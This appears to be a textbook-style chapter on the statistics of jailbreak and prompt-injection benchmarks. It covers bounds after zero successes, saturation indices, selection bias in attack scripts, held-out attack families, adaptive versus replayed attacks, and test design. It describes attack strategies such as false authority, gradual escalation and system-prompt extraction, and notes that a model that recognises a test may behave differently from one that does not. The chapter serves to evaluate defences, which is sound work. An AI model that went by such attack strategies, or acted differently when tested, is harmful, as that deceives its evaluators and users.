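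## When nearly every attack fails or nearly every attack works

A set of scripts can compare two models only if some scripts work against one and not the other. When nearly every script fails against every model, or nearly every script works, the benchmark is saturated and its scores no longer distinguish the models. Fixed attacks are already close to saturation against the strongest models. In tests by the Italian research institute AI4I (2026), attacks built from fixed templates succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts against each model, while attacks that another model rewrote after each refusal still got through.

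### Zero successes in a hundred scripts

Suppose a third model, C, withstands all 100 scripts in the example. Every bootstrap resample then contains 100 failed attacks, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The usual formula for the standard error also gives zero. Taken literally, these results would mean that no attack of this sort could ever work against C.

A better approach is to ask how high the true success rate *p* could be before a clean result became implausible. With *n* independent attacks, the chance of no successes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives an exact 95% upper bound,

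*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is roughly 3/*n*. For 100 independent scripts the bound is 3.0%. If the 20 families are the independent units, it is 13.9%.

The higher bound holds however similar the scripts in a family are. It limits the share of families in which at least one of five scripts would work, and the average success rate can't exceed that share. The lower bound holds only if the scripts in a family are completely independent. Between these extremes, the bound depends on the intraclass correlation ρ. The table assumes that families' success rates follow the Beta distribution described earlier.

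| ρ within families | 95% upper bound after zero successes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.5% |
| 0.5 | 6.4% |
| 0.77 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 13.9% |

C's results don't vary, so evaluators can't use them to estimate ρ. They have to use a value estimated from other models' results on the same scripts. A's results gave 0.77, which would put C's bound at 9.5%.

If each script fails ten times against C, the 1,000 failures lower the bound to 0.3% for these 100 scripts, but the family-level bound for new attacks is still 13.9% because repeating scripts doesn't add families. The bound also covers only successes that the judge would flag. If the judge catches 80% of real successes, the bound on real successes is 13.9/0.8, or about 17%.

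Models can still be compared when no attack works against one of them. At least one script worked against A in seven families and against B in four, and none worked against C. A sign test on families gives p = 0.016 for C against A and p = 0.125 for C against B. So there is good evidence that C is harder to break than A with attacks of this sort, but not that it is harder to break than B.

By the same arithmetic, if all 100 scripts work, the lower bound on the success rate is 97.0% with independent scripts and 86.1% with independent families.

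### A zero in a system card

Developers now publish results like C's. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports a 0% success rate for such attacks on browser agents across 129 test scenarios.

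The upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3% if the scenarios are independent, but 9.5% if they are variations on 30 ideas. Both figures are encouraging about the attacks tested, but neither shows that the problem is solved. In a more general prompt-injection test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

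A result based on many attempts may cover few scenarios. In an earlier test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and reported between about 2,200 and 3,200 attempts for each result. If the attacker used all of its attempts, each result covers only about 22 to 32 environments.

A zero also applies only to the setting where evaluators measured it. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a system with a graphical interface and no safeguards, it succeeded on 17.8% of single attempts. Results also vary by type of attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). A judge that wrongly flagged one response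 in 2,000 could account for the entire 0.05%.

Some reports give a null result without a rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, states in its summary that the company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A reader needs to know how many independent attempts were made to turn a statement like this into an upper bound on the success rate.

### How far a clean result can move belief

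An upper bound rules out high success rates. Kaur instead calculates how much a clean result, meaning zero successful attacks, should change the odds that a model is dangerous. Kaur's **evidential ceiling** is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses, given a fixed testing budget. No benchmark result is more reassuring than a clean one, so the factor by which a clean result shifts the odds is the ceiling on reassurance.

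Suppose the dangerous model fails at a rate *p* and the acceptable one at a lower rate *rp*. The chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n* for the first and (1 − *rp*)^*n* for the second. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds of danger by

Λ = [(1 − *p*)/(1 − *rp*)]^*n*.

A value of 1 means no evidence, and smaller values are more reassuring. Kaur usually sets *r* to 0.5, on the grounds that a 50% reduction is the most common claim in safety reports. The table applies the formula to the example, first with 100 independent scripts and then with 20 families that each succeed or fail as a whole.

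| Rates compared | Λ for 100 scripts | Λ for 20 families |
|---|---|---|
| 18% and 9% | 0.00003 | 0.12 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Suppose someone considered attack success rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely, then saw every attack fail. They would now give the higher rate a 38% chance if the scripts were independent, or 47% if only the families were. Reducing the odds of the higher rate tenfold would take 458 independent trials, all failures. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take 4,602.

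Kaur derives the required reduction in the odds of danger from how bad each mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start even, a clean result has to cut the odds a hundredfold. That takes 915 trials for rates of 1% and 0.5%. Kaur also assumes that no benchmark can exceed 100,000 independent trials, so a clean result can't even halve the odds when the dangerous rate is below about one in 72,000.

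The calculation is right, but its conclusion depends heavily on the two failure rates being compared. It is hard to tell 1% from 0.5%, because it takes 458 trials without a failure to cut the odds that the model is the more dangerous one tenfold. If the alternative to 1% is a model that never fails, the same reduction takes 230. If the dangerous model would fail 10% of the time and the acceptable one 0.5%, 100 independent scripts without a failure cut the odds more than 20,000-fold. The impossibility result therefore applies to distinguishing two very low rates, and a clean result can still rule out a high one.

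The limit of 100,000 is also debatable, since AI4I has already made half that many attempts per model. But attempts that share templates are not independent, so the effective number in such a test is probably much smaller, and raising it requires new ideas as well as computing power.

A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones also has a higher ceiling. Kaur extends the formula by replacing *p* and *rp* with the chances that a procedure succeeds against a dangerous model and against an acceptable one. For example, if those chances are 90% and 10%, a single failed attempt divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If they are 90% and 85%, it cuts the odds by only a third, because the procedure usually succeeds against acceptable models too. A benchmark on which nearly every attack works is therefore uninformative, even though its attacks are strong.

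These chances are hard to measure. Measuring the first requires a reference model known to have the weakness, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently from the reference. An attempt here means a whole campaign, so an expert who sends a hundred messages, adjusting each to the last reply, has run one trial. Counting each message as a trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### Finding saturation in the results for each script

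Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are near the highest level anyone has observed. If the scores are close together but not near that ceiling, they call it stagnation. Their index divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by its standard error to give *R*, and then computes

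*S* = exp(−*R*²).

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the error. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, most of which measure capabilities, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the team counts as high saturation.

For a small attack benchmark, the index depends too much on how the sample size is defined. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of items, so 100 scripts count as 10. If the best model withstood 82% of 100 scripts and the fifth-best 70%, the index would be 0.67 with a sample size of 10, but 0.02 with the full 100. When the team switched to the full number of items, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category out of five, although their order changed little. The team also found less saturation in larger benchmarks, but this is partly built into the index, because a larger sample size reduces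 the standard error.

A more direct check uses the results for each script. Scripts that worked against all the models or none of them can't help to rank the models, so the check excludes them and counts how many families the rest come from. For A and B, 20 scripts remain, from five families.

This count can show saturation that isn't visible in the average. If the same 50 scripts worked against every model and the other 50 against none, every model would score 50%, yet the benchmark would be completely saturated. In the simulated nuclear control room, by contrast, the models had similar averages but different weaknesses.

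More of the data for such checks is now public. AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank* holds responses to individual items from 270 benchmarks. One of them, JailbreakBench, has 2,001 items and results for ten models, and its AIMS page marks it as saturated.

### Near-perfect scores on the resistance scale

Spagliardi and colleagues argue that item response theory can separate models even when their scores are close to perfect. On a set of 1,000 adversarial dialogues from Anthropic, 67 of 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, but their estimated resistances θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. In their example, scores of 0.957 and 0.999 look similar, but the corresponding resistances can be almost five units apart.

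On 1,000 items, scores of 95.7% and 99.9% mean 43 failures and 1 failure. If the items are independent, chance is not a plausible explanation for that difference. The scores look similar only because they are written as shares of successes. Converting them to log-odds gives 3.1 and 6.9, a gap of 3.8, without using item response theory to estimate item difficulties.

The same conversion makes scores at the top of the scale very sensitive to single items. Going from one failure to two lowers the log-odds by 0.7, while going from 43 to 44 lowers them by 0.02. One wrong verdict from the judge could therefore change a near-perfect model's score substantially. In the two-parameter model, the size of the change also depends on the item's discrimination.

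The prior matters more at the top as well. Spagliardi and colleagues use a normal prior for θ with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The most probable value is then the one at which

θ = Σ *a*(*x* − P),

where *x* is 1 for each item withstood and P is the predicted chance of withstanding it. The right-hand side is the number of predicted failures minus the number observed, with each item weighted by its discrimination. An estimate of 6.06 therefore means that the fitted model predicts about six more weighted failures than actually occurred. Without the prior, the two totals would match.

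The table shows the effect in a simplified case with 1,000 items that all have a discrimination of 1 and the same difficulty, chosen so that 43 failures give a θ of 1.19. These discrimination and difficulty values are not the paper's estimates.

| Failures | Prior SD of 1 | Prior SD of 2 | No prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 0 | 3.7 | 4.8 | Infinite |

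The prior hardly changes the estimate for the model with 43 failures, but it shifts the estimate for the model with one failure by 1.5 units. The reported standard error doesn't reflect this sensitivity. For the model with one failure, it is 1.0 without a prior and only 0.43 with the narrower prior, because the formula treats the prior as extra information.

The order of 0.957 and 0.999 is well supported, but the distance between them is uncertain, and so is the order of models that differ by one or two failures. A benchmark of 100 scripts would typically produce four failures for one of these two models and none for the other. That gives p = 0.125 even if all the scripts are independent, so their order would be uncertain too.

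### Harder scripts, more attempts and finer grades

When nearly every attack fails, the best remedy is usually to use harder scripts, because a script is most informative about a model that has an even chance of withstanding it. The harder scripts need to come from new families, or they will mostly repeat the same evidence. Public competitions are one source, such as the large prompt injection competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on. In Akhtar and colleagues' data, benchmarks assembled by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Keeping the test items private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Scores on the new scripts are not comparable with scores on the previous version unless evaluators link the two.

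Evaluators can also raise low success rates by allowing more attempts per goal, which requires no new scripts. Strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Success rates against rival models reached up to 92%, so extra attempts can move a benchmark from one end of the scale towards the other. However, the new score describes a more persistent attacker, and the number of families stays the same. If nearly every attack works, evaluators can instead report the success rate for a single attempt.

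A judge can also grade how far each attack got. Suppose two models never comply fully with any of 100 scripts, but one gives partial help on 25 and the other on 5. Both have an attack success rate of zero, but a graded score separates them. When every attack works, grading the severity of the responses can also separate models. Spagliardi and colleagues counted only the highest safety category as safe and acknowledge that this discards information about severity. Graded scores help only if partial compliance predicts full compliance under stronger attacks, which evaluators would have to test. Graded scores also depend more on the judge, because judges find borderline responses hardest to assess.

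Retiring scripts that no longer separate models saves money but adds no evidence. If evaluators removed the 80 scripts that gave the same result for A and B, the success rates would change from 30% and 18% to 80% and 20%. The gap would grow from 12 points to 60, but the comparison would still rest on the same 20 scripts, 16 that worked only on A and 4 that worked only on B. Akhtar and colleagues recommend writing the rules for retirement when designing the benchmark. Retired attacks are still worth running occasionally because a model update could make an old one work again.

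### Scripts kept because they worked

People often make a benchmark harder by trying many scripts against one model and keeping the ones that work. This biases any comparison that includes that model. In the example, 14 scripts worked against both A and B.

| Scripts kept | Success rate against A | Success rate against B |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 30% | 18% |
| The 30 that broke A | 100% | 47% |
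| The 18 that broke B | 78% | 100% |

If the attack scripts were selected because they broke one of the two models, that model will look worse than the other. Rerunning the scripts won't correct this if the outcomes are stable, because the model really is weak against the scripts chosen for breaking it.

When outcomes vary between runs, chance adds a second bias. Suppose two models are equally vulnerable, and each of 1,000 candidate scripts has a 10% chance of working on any run against either model. Designers run every script once against the first model and keep the 100 or so that work. The attack success rate on those runs is 100%, but it would be about 10% if the designers ran the kept scripts against the second model or reran them against the first. A developer who tests an unchanged model on the scripts that broke it last time would therefore appear to have improved it by about 90 percentage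 points.

Actually training A against those scripts would instead bias the comparison in A's favor. If A's developer fixed all 30 weaknesses, the new version would score 0% on the selected scripts and B would still score 47%. That comparison would show that the fixes worked, but it would be unfair to B, whose developer had no chance to train against the scripts.

Selecting scripts with a third model removes the direct advantage, but it can still make whichever model shares more weaknesses with the third look more vulnerable. Keeping every script that broke either A or B treats the two alike. The 34 scripts that remain have success rates of 88% and 53%, which rank the models correctly but greatly overstate how often the original 100 scripts succeed.

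Designers can also keep a random sample of the scripts that failed and give them more weight to recover the original rates. Suppose they keep the 30 that broke A and seven of the other 70, and count each of those seven ten times. A's rate is then 30 out of 100 again. B's estimate is correct on average but very imprecise, because the four scripts that broke B alone are among the 70. B's estimated rate is 24% if the sample includes one of those four and 14% if it includes none.

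## What known attacks say about attacks not yet tried

A claim that model A is easier to break than model B usually covers attacks nobody has written yet, as well as those in the benchmark. Whether the 12-point gap between the two models extends to new attacks depends on where those attacks come from.

### Four kinds of new attack

The next attack on A or B might be another run of one of the 100 scripts, a new script from one of the 20 families, a script from a family outside the set, or an attack that someone develops by probing the model itself. The table shows how evaluators can estimate the gap in each case and how precise the estimate is in the example.

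| New attacks | Method | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| New runs of the same scripts | Several runs per script | Unknown with one run per script |
| New scripts in the same families | Resample scripts within each family | About 2 points |
| New families of a similar kind | Family bootstrap, *t* interval, or a mixed-effects model with a model-by-family term | 8.8 points |
| Attacks by an adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacks on each model | None available from replayed scripts |

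The estimand is an average over new runs, scripts and families drawn from the same source for both models. An adaptive attacker tailors its attacks to each model and needs only one that works, so an average over 100 scripts is weak evidence about the attacker's chance of success.

For instance, suppose another model gives the same results as B on all 100 scripts but also has a weakness that a skilled attacker would find in an hour. No analysis of those results can distinguish the two models. Random sampling helps with new families of a similar kind, because a weakness that many families exploit would probably have shown up in the 20 tested. But an adaptive attacker also looks for weaknesses that few families exploit. To measure those, evaluators have to let attackers work on each model with the same budget.

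### The random-draw assumption

The standard error of 8.8 points is calculated as if the 20 attack families were a random draw from a large collection that also includes future families. Attack families aren't chosen this way, but the calculation can still be valid if the tested and future families are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes them in how well they work against A or B.

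There is some reason to expect untried attacks to resemble known ones. A text of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) can take about 10^250 forms, but Damianakis and Psounis (2026) argue in *SoK* that working prompt injections follow a fairly small number of strategies. They sort these into six mechanisms, such as faking the source of an instruction or supplying a reason to comply. Attacks through newer channels, such as the descriptions of an agent's tools, fit the same six. If new attacks mostly recombine old mechanisms, results on known attack families should carry over to some extent. But categories this broad would fit almost any attack, and two attacks that share a mechanism can have very different success rates.

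The same study also has evidence against the assumption. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and labelled several thousand of them by mechanism. Widely used benchmarks covered only some of these mechanisms. Participants in LLMail-Inject, a competition in which attackers could adapt, favoured mechanisms that those benchmarks undersample.

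The way designers collect attacks makes such differences likely. For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues took techniques from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. They tried several documented versions of each technique on about 15 development prompts and kept the versions that succeeded most often against three models. This selection makes the set stronger than a random sample of what attackers try. In the two competitions in Damianakis and Psounis's collection, only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their aim. Publication weakens a set, because it gives developers time to train against the attacks. Some of the MLCommons techniques are several years old, and the team could not always reproduce the published success rates. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and this may differ between A and B.

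If real attackers use the tested families in different proportions than the test did, but each family works as well as it did in the test, evaluators can easily correct for the mismatch by reweighting the results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Intervention*, a textbook chapter on when results carry over to new settings, calls this covariate shift. Suppose half of all real attacks came from families 6 and 7, which always work against both models, and the rest came equally from the other 18 families. The weighted success rates would be 61% for A and 54% for B, a gap of 7 points instead of 12. However, reweighting can't account for a family with no scripts in the set.

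### Holding out one family at a time

Evaluators can test how well results carry over between the families they have. Leave-one-family-out validation hides each family in turn and predicts its results from the others:

1. Set aside family 1, with both models' results on its five scripts.
2. Calculate the gap on the other 95 scripts. There are 26 successes against A and 18 against B, which gives 8.4 points.
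3. Use that gap as the prediction for family 1.
4. Compare it with the actual gap. Four of the five scripts worked against A and none against B, a gap of 80 points, so the prediction is 72 points too low.
5. Put family 1 back and repeat with each of the others.

| Family held out | Gap in the other 19 (points) | Gap in the held-out family | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 8.4 | 80 | 72 |
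| 5 | 16.8 | −80 | −97 |
| Any of the other 15 | 12.6 | 0 | −13 |

The typical error (the root mean square) is 40 points, the same as if we had predicted no gap for every family. So in this example, knowing that A did worse on 19 families doesn't help predict the gap on the twentieth.

A new benchmark is easier to predict than a single family, because the differences between families partly average out. The standard deviation of the gap across families is 39 points, so the difference between two averages of 20 families each has a standard deviation of 39 × √(2/20), or about 12 points. If another team wrote 20 new families of the same sort, it would probably find a gap of 12 ± 26 points, or between −14 and 38.

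Evaluators should hold out the whole family. When they hide one script at a time and predict it from the rest of its family, the typical error is 25 points per script, compared with 45 when the whole family is missing. The smaller error shows how well results carry over to near-copies. Evaluators who have used the results to tune anything, such as a defence's threshold, also need to redo the tuning without the held-out family.

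### What a stable sign shows

In all 20 rounds, A was still the more vulnerable model on the remaining families. This was bound to happen because no single family accounts for more than a third of the total gap. The sign test on the same families gave p = 0.375, so a result can pass this check easily and still be weak.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues report checks of this kind for the 17 attack families of TACT-Bench. Whichever single family the team left out, the new attacks still beat the strongest older method, adding an unrelated harmless task still raised the success rate further, and the two defences still helped. The team also divided the families into groups of eight and nine in all 24,310 possible ways. The new attacks beat each older method in 96.6% to 99.9% of these groups, and adding the harmless task raised the success rate in all of them.

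A figure of 96.6% sounds close to certain, but the family bootstrap interval for the comparison with the strongest older method just includes zero. The two results agree. If a difference has a standard deviation of *S* across families, the average over 17 families has a standard error of *S*/√17. The average over a random half of those families varies around the full average with a standard deviation of

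√[(*S*²/8.5) × (1 − 1/2)] = *S*/√17,

which is the same amount. The factor of 1/2 is there because each half contains half of all the families available. The share of halves with a positive difference is therefore roughly one minus the one-sided p-value. A share of 96.6% corresponds to a two-sided p-value of about 0.07. The split-half check repeats the family-level test in another form and adds no new evidence.

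The example gives a similar result. A looks more vulnerable in 82% of the possible selections of ten families from the 20, the models tie in 16%, and B looks more vulnerable in under 3%.

If the estimate keeps the same sign when any one family is left out, no single family is responsible for the result. The range of the estimates is more informative than their sign. For the harmless task, the increase in success rate stayed between 13.6 and 19.0 points whichever family the team left out. The rate rose in 13 families, fell in three and stayed the same in one (p = 0.02 in a sign test), so this result has better support than the comparison with the strongest older method.

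All of these checks use only 17 attack ideas from one team, which tested them in one simulated shop with one main model playing the customer. Another team's attacks could differ in ways that no split of these 17 would reveal. Hashemi Rad and colleagues acknowledge that their attack families can't replace tests in other domains.

### Defences tested on attacks they were not trained on

Developers test defences on attack families held out of training to show that the defences do more than memorise their training attacks. Two results from 2026 look very strong.

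*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvGuard, a detector for attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. It checks each message separately and looks for clusters of similar messages within a session. The main tests used four attack methods, based on paraphrasing, optimisation, a trained attacking agent and random mutation. When the team held out each attack family in turn, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the unseen family's messages and raised no false alarms.

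The four methods work differently, but they can all produce a series of similar messages, which is what AdvGuard looks for. Holding out one method doesn't remove that pattern from the training data. Nayan and colleagues note that a gradual attack need not consist of similar messages, and a method without that similarity would be a much harder test. In the team's tests on mixed traffic, AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of attack messages, so the held-out methods were apparently no harder to detect than the familiar ones.

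The team also ran two attacks that adapt to the model's replies with AdvGuard in place. The attacks recovered the exact hidden instructions in at most 1% of cases. This is better evidence than a replay, but the team used the attacks' released versions with default settings, and nobody had redesigned them to get around this detector.

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that strengthens or weakens selected parts of a model's internal processing. It trained the defence on three types of harmful prompt and tested it on nine, six of which were new. With only 60 harmful and 60 harmless training examples, the share of attacks rejected rose from 43% to 97% for OpenChat-3.5 and from 62% to 99% for a DeepSeek model.

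These shares combine the familiar attack types with the new ones. If the nine types had equal numbers of prompts and every failure came from the six new types, the defended OpenChat model would still have rejected 96% of the prompts of the new types. The defence clearly carries over to attacks with other names. How far it carries over to attacks based on other ideas depends on how similar the methods are, and some are closely related. GCG, one of the training attacks, improves on a search method from an earlier attack called AutoPrompt, and a later version of GCG applies the search to several requests and models at once. If a defence trained on one of these attacks stops another, that is little evidence that it would stop an attack based on a different idea.

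Refusing more often also helps against every unseen attack. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 120 examples made OpenChat reject 99.6% of attacks, but it then answered only 11% of harmless requests, compared with 97% for AttentionSwitch. AttentionSwitch's refusal rate on harmless requests that look harmful rose from 4.0% to 7.6%, so a small part of its success may come from refusing more often in general.

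The number of held-out attack families limits both results. If a defence stops all of four independent families, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar families that would defeat it is 53%. With six families, the bound is 39%.

A harder test would hold out a whole mechanism instead of a named method. Damianakis and Psounis's labels make this possible for prompt injections. Since most attacks combine several techniques, the training set would have to exclude every attack that uses the held-out mechanism, even alongside others.

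### What fixed replay leaves out

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks could defeat defences that had looked strong on fixed sets of attacks.

Lee and colleagues say that their fixed benchmark, which replays recorded sessions in a simulated nuclear control room, doesn't estimate how vulnerable each model would be to an attacker who adapts to it. Replaying the same messages to every model removes one source of chance, so differences in the results come from the models and their defences. But the attacking program wrote some of the sessions against one particular model, so the set may over-represent that model's weaknesses.

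A replayed attack also cannot adapt to the replies it gets. The attacking program wrote each message after seeing a summary of the effects of its previous one. In a replay against other operators, the next message is the same even if they reacted differently. The table compares success rates for fresh sessions, in which the program could adapt, with those for replayed sessions.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4-mini, fresh | GPT-5.4-mini, replayed | Claude Haiku 4.5, fresh | Claude Haiku 4.5, replayed |
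|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming false authority | 37.8% | 22.6% | 54.2% | 16.1% |
| Gradual escalation | 29.2% | 4.9% | 50.3% | 12.2% |
| False urgency | 18.9% | 8.3% | 34.5% | 4.2% |
| Extracting hidden information | 9.0% | 13.8% | 10.6% | 3.4% |

Replayed attacks succeeded less often in seven of the eight comparisons. The success rate of gradual escalation, which builds on the model's earlier replies, fell by more than three-quarters against both models. False urgency's rate fell even more against Claude Haiku 4.5, so the mismatch between replayed messages and the model's new replies can't fully explain the drop. The replayed set also has a different mix of test conditions, and some of its rates are based on very few successes (13.8% is four sessions out of 29).

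Here the replayed success rate ranges from about one-eighth to one and a half times the fresh rate, depending on the strategy and the model. Because the ratio varies, evaluators can't get the adaptive rate for a new model by multiplying its replayed rate by a fixed factor, and have to measure it instead.

### When developers train on known attacks

Even a perfect sample of today's attacks becomes less representative once developers respond to it. Suppose A's developer trains A against families 1 to 4 and nothing else changes. The benchmark's attack success rate against A falls from 30% to 14%, below B's 18%, although A is exactly as vulnerable to new families as before. In Stanford AIMS Lab's terms this is concept drift, because A's response to a given attack has changed, so reweighting the old results can't correct for it.

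The MLCommons benchmark results may already reflect such training. Overall, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them. The rise averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, so the average for the five larger ones was close to zero. The share of unsafe responses fell under attack for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, and rose by only 3.3 points for GPT-OSS 120B.

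Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the small and negative changes, and each has different implications for new attacks:

- The model may not have understood a disguised request. A more capable successor might understand it and comply.
- The judge may have misread a disguised response. In that case the model is more vulnerable than its score suggests.
- The model may have recognised the form of a known jailbreak. This protects it only from attacks that look similar.
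- The model may have recognised the harmful request inside the attack. This is the explanation under which the result is most likely to carry over.

The published results can't separate these explanations. Maple and colleagues expect that developers may increasingly train models to refuse prompts with known jailbreak features. The researchers may later test separately whether models refuse because of those features or because of the harm requested.

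Judge error adds to the uncertainty. On 859 responses with human labels, the judge missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. The second rate can't apply to the whole benchmark, because models that never gave an unsafe response would then score 37.9%, about twice the 18.65% observed. The labelled responses were probably much harder to judge than those in the full test, so evaluators can't use these error rates to correct the benchmark's scores.

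Results on one kind of attack were also a poor guide to results on another. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and attacks that ask for the answer in a set structure 32.8%. Four other categories, including encodings and direct attempts to override instructions, ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. Results on plain requests were not much better as a guide to results under attack. Without attacks, the share of unsafe responses ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. With attacks, it ranged from 14.78% to 22.66% across all eleven kinds of harm, and was 16.67% for violent crimes.

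Evaluators can look for the effects of training on known attacks by comparing a model's results on older and newer ones. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends this comparison for ordinary benchmarks, since a model can't have memorised questions written after its training data ends. Suppose attacks from before model A's training cutoff succeed 10% of the time and later ones 40%. The later attacks may be stronger, so evaluators also need to test a reference model that is older than both sets. If its rates are 30% and 35%, the later attacks are about 5 points stronger, and the other 25 points of A's increase probably reflect its training on the older attacks.

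### Forecasting attack success

Some forecasts extrapolate from rare successes. Suppose evaluators generate 1,000 scripts with one program and run each many times. They find that 100 scripts work at least 0.1% of the time, ten at least 1%, and one at least 10%. Each time the minimum success rate rises tenfold, the number of scripts that meet it falls tenfold. If the pattern continued, 10,000 scripts would include about one that nearly always works, even though none of the first 1,000 did.

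This approach can warn of attacks that a small test would miss, but the forecast covers only further scripts from the same program. The forecast also depends on the few strongest scripts, so if all ten scripts that work at least 1% of the time belong to one family, it describes the variation within that family. The same limit applies to forecasts of what happens after more attempts, such as SABER's prediction of best-of-1,000 rates, which was accurate for attempts of the same kind.

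In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) forecast attack success from the capabilities of the attacker and the target. They removed the safety training from 22 language models and had them attack other models in more than 500 pairings, using two adaptive methods with up to 25 attempts per goal. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and converted the scores to log-odds. For most targets, the log-odds of attack success rose linearly with the attacker's lead over the target on this scale.

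The median slope was 1.5, so each extra unit of the attacker's lead multiplied the odds of success by about 4.5. If a target's score improved from 80% to 90% while the attacker stayed the same, a success rate of 50% would fall to about 23%. Panfilov and colleagues predicted from this trend that human red-teamers would become less effective as models overtake them.

The forecast uses data on adaptive attacks, which replayed scripts don't provide, but it also has limits. The general trend excludes the three earliest Llama models because they resisted attacks far better than their capability suggested. A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 models matched the results for stronger commercial models that were not used to fit it. But those models were all more capable than every attacker, so the test covered only the end of the curve where attacks rarely succeed. Stronger attack methods also shifted the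 curve, so a forecast holds only until someone invents a better method.

Safety training can matter more than capability. On the leaderboard by Timm and colleagues, most of the expert-built attacks were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and none were for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. General capability can hardly explain that difference. The general trend would also predict the same success rate for models A and B if they had the same MMLU-Pro score.

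## Choosing the method and the number of attacks for a claim

None of these forecasts replaces a direct test of the two models. An evaluator planning such a test starts from the claim, because it determines both the analysis and whether to spend the budget on new attack families, more scripts or more runs.

### Matching the method to the claim

| Claim | Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Sign that it has failed |
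|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is more vulnerable than B to attacks like these (two models, shared scripts) | Paired difference for each family, then a *t* interval over families | Both models' results on every script, with family labels | New families resemble the tested ones, which are independent of one another | The answer depends on one family, or on how someone grouped the scripts |
| Some of these models are more vulnerable than others (many models, shared scripts) | Mixed-effects regression with a model-by-family term, corrected for the number of pairs | Every model's results on the same scripts, ideally from 20 or more families | The gap varies between families about equally for every pair of models | The model-by-family variance comes out as zero, or a pair's *t* interval disagrees with the regression |
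| Models are becoming more resistant (many models over time) | Item response theory with fixed script difficulties | Dozens of models at least, to calibrate the scripts | One resistance per model, and scripts that stay equally hard to withstand | Old scripts become easier to withstand than fresh ones, or families rank the models differently |
| This year's model is more resistant than last year's (changed script sets) | Run the old model on the new scripts or, if it is gone, link the two sets | The old model, or shared models or anchor scripts from several families | The anchors are as hard to withstand as before | Anchors shift by different amounts, or shared models give a different link |

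Sometimes a plain table of results by attack family is better than any of these methods. In the example, only five of the 20 families separate A from B. A regression would reduce these results to a 12-point gap with a wide interval, hiding that the two models have different weaknesses. A developer deciding what to fix needs to know which families worked. A table is also safer with fewer than about ten families, because the estimate of how much the gap varies between them is very rough. Readers who expect a different mix of attacks can reweight the table. With 20 families it takes half a page, so it is worth publishing even alongside a statistical model.

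### Dividing 500 runs

Suppose an evaluator can do 500 runs per model. For each run of a script, let the difference be 1 if the attack worked only against A, −1 if it worked only against B, and 0 otherwise. This difference is the sum of the true gap, a deviation for the family, a deviation for the script within its family, and a deviation for the run.

With F families, S scripts per family and R runs per script, the average contains F independent family deviations, FS script deviations and FSR run deviations. Averaging *n* independent deviations divides their variance by *n*, so

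variance of the gap = family variance/F + script variance/(FS) + run variance/(FSR).

The table's variances of 0.12, 0.05 and 0.10 are invented, but for 20 families of five scripts, with each script run once, they give a standard error of 8.7 points, close to the 8.8 in the example.

| Design (500 runs per model) | Family term | Script term | Run term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 families, 5 scripts each, 5 runs each | 0.0060 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.082 |
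| 20 families, 25 scripts each, 1 run each | 0.0060 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.079 |
| 100 families, 5 scripts each, 1 run each | 0.0012 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.039 |

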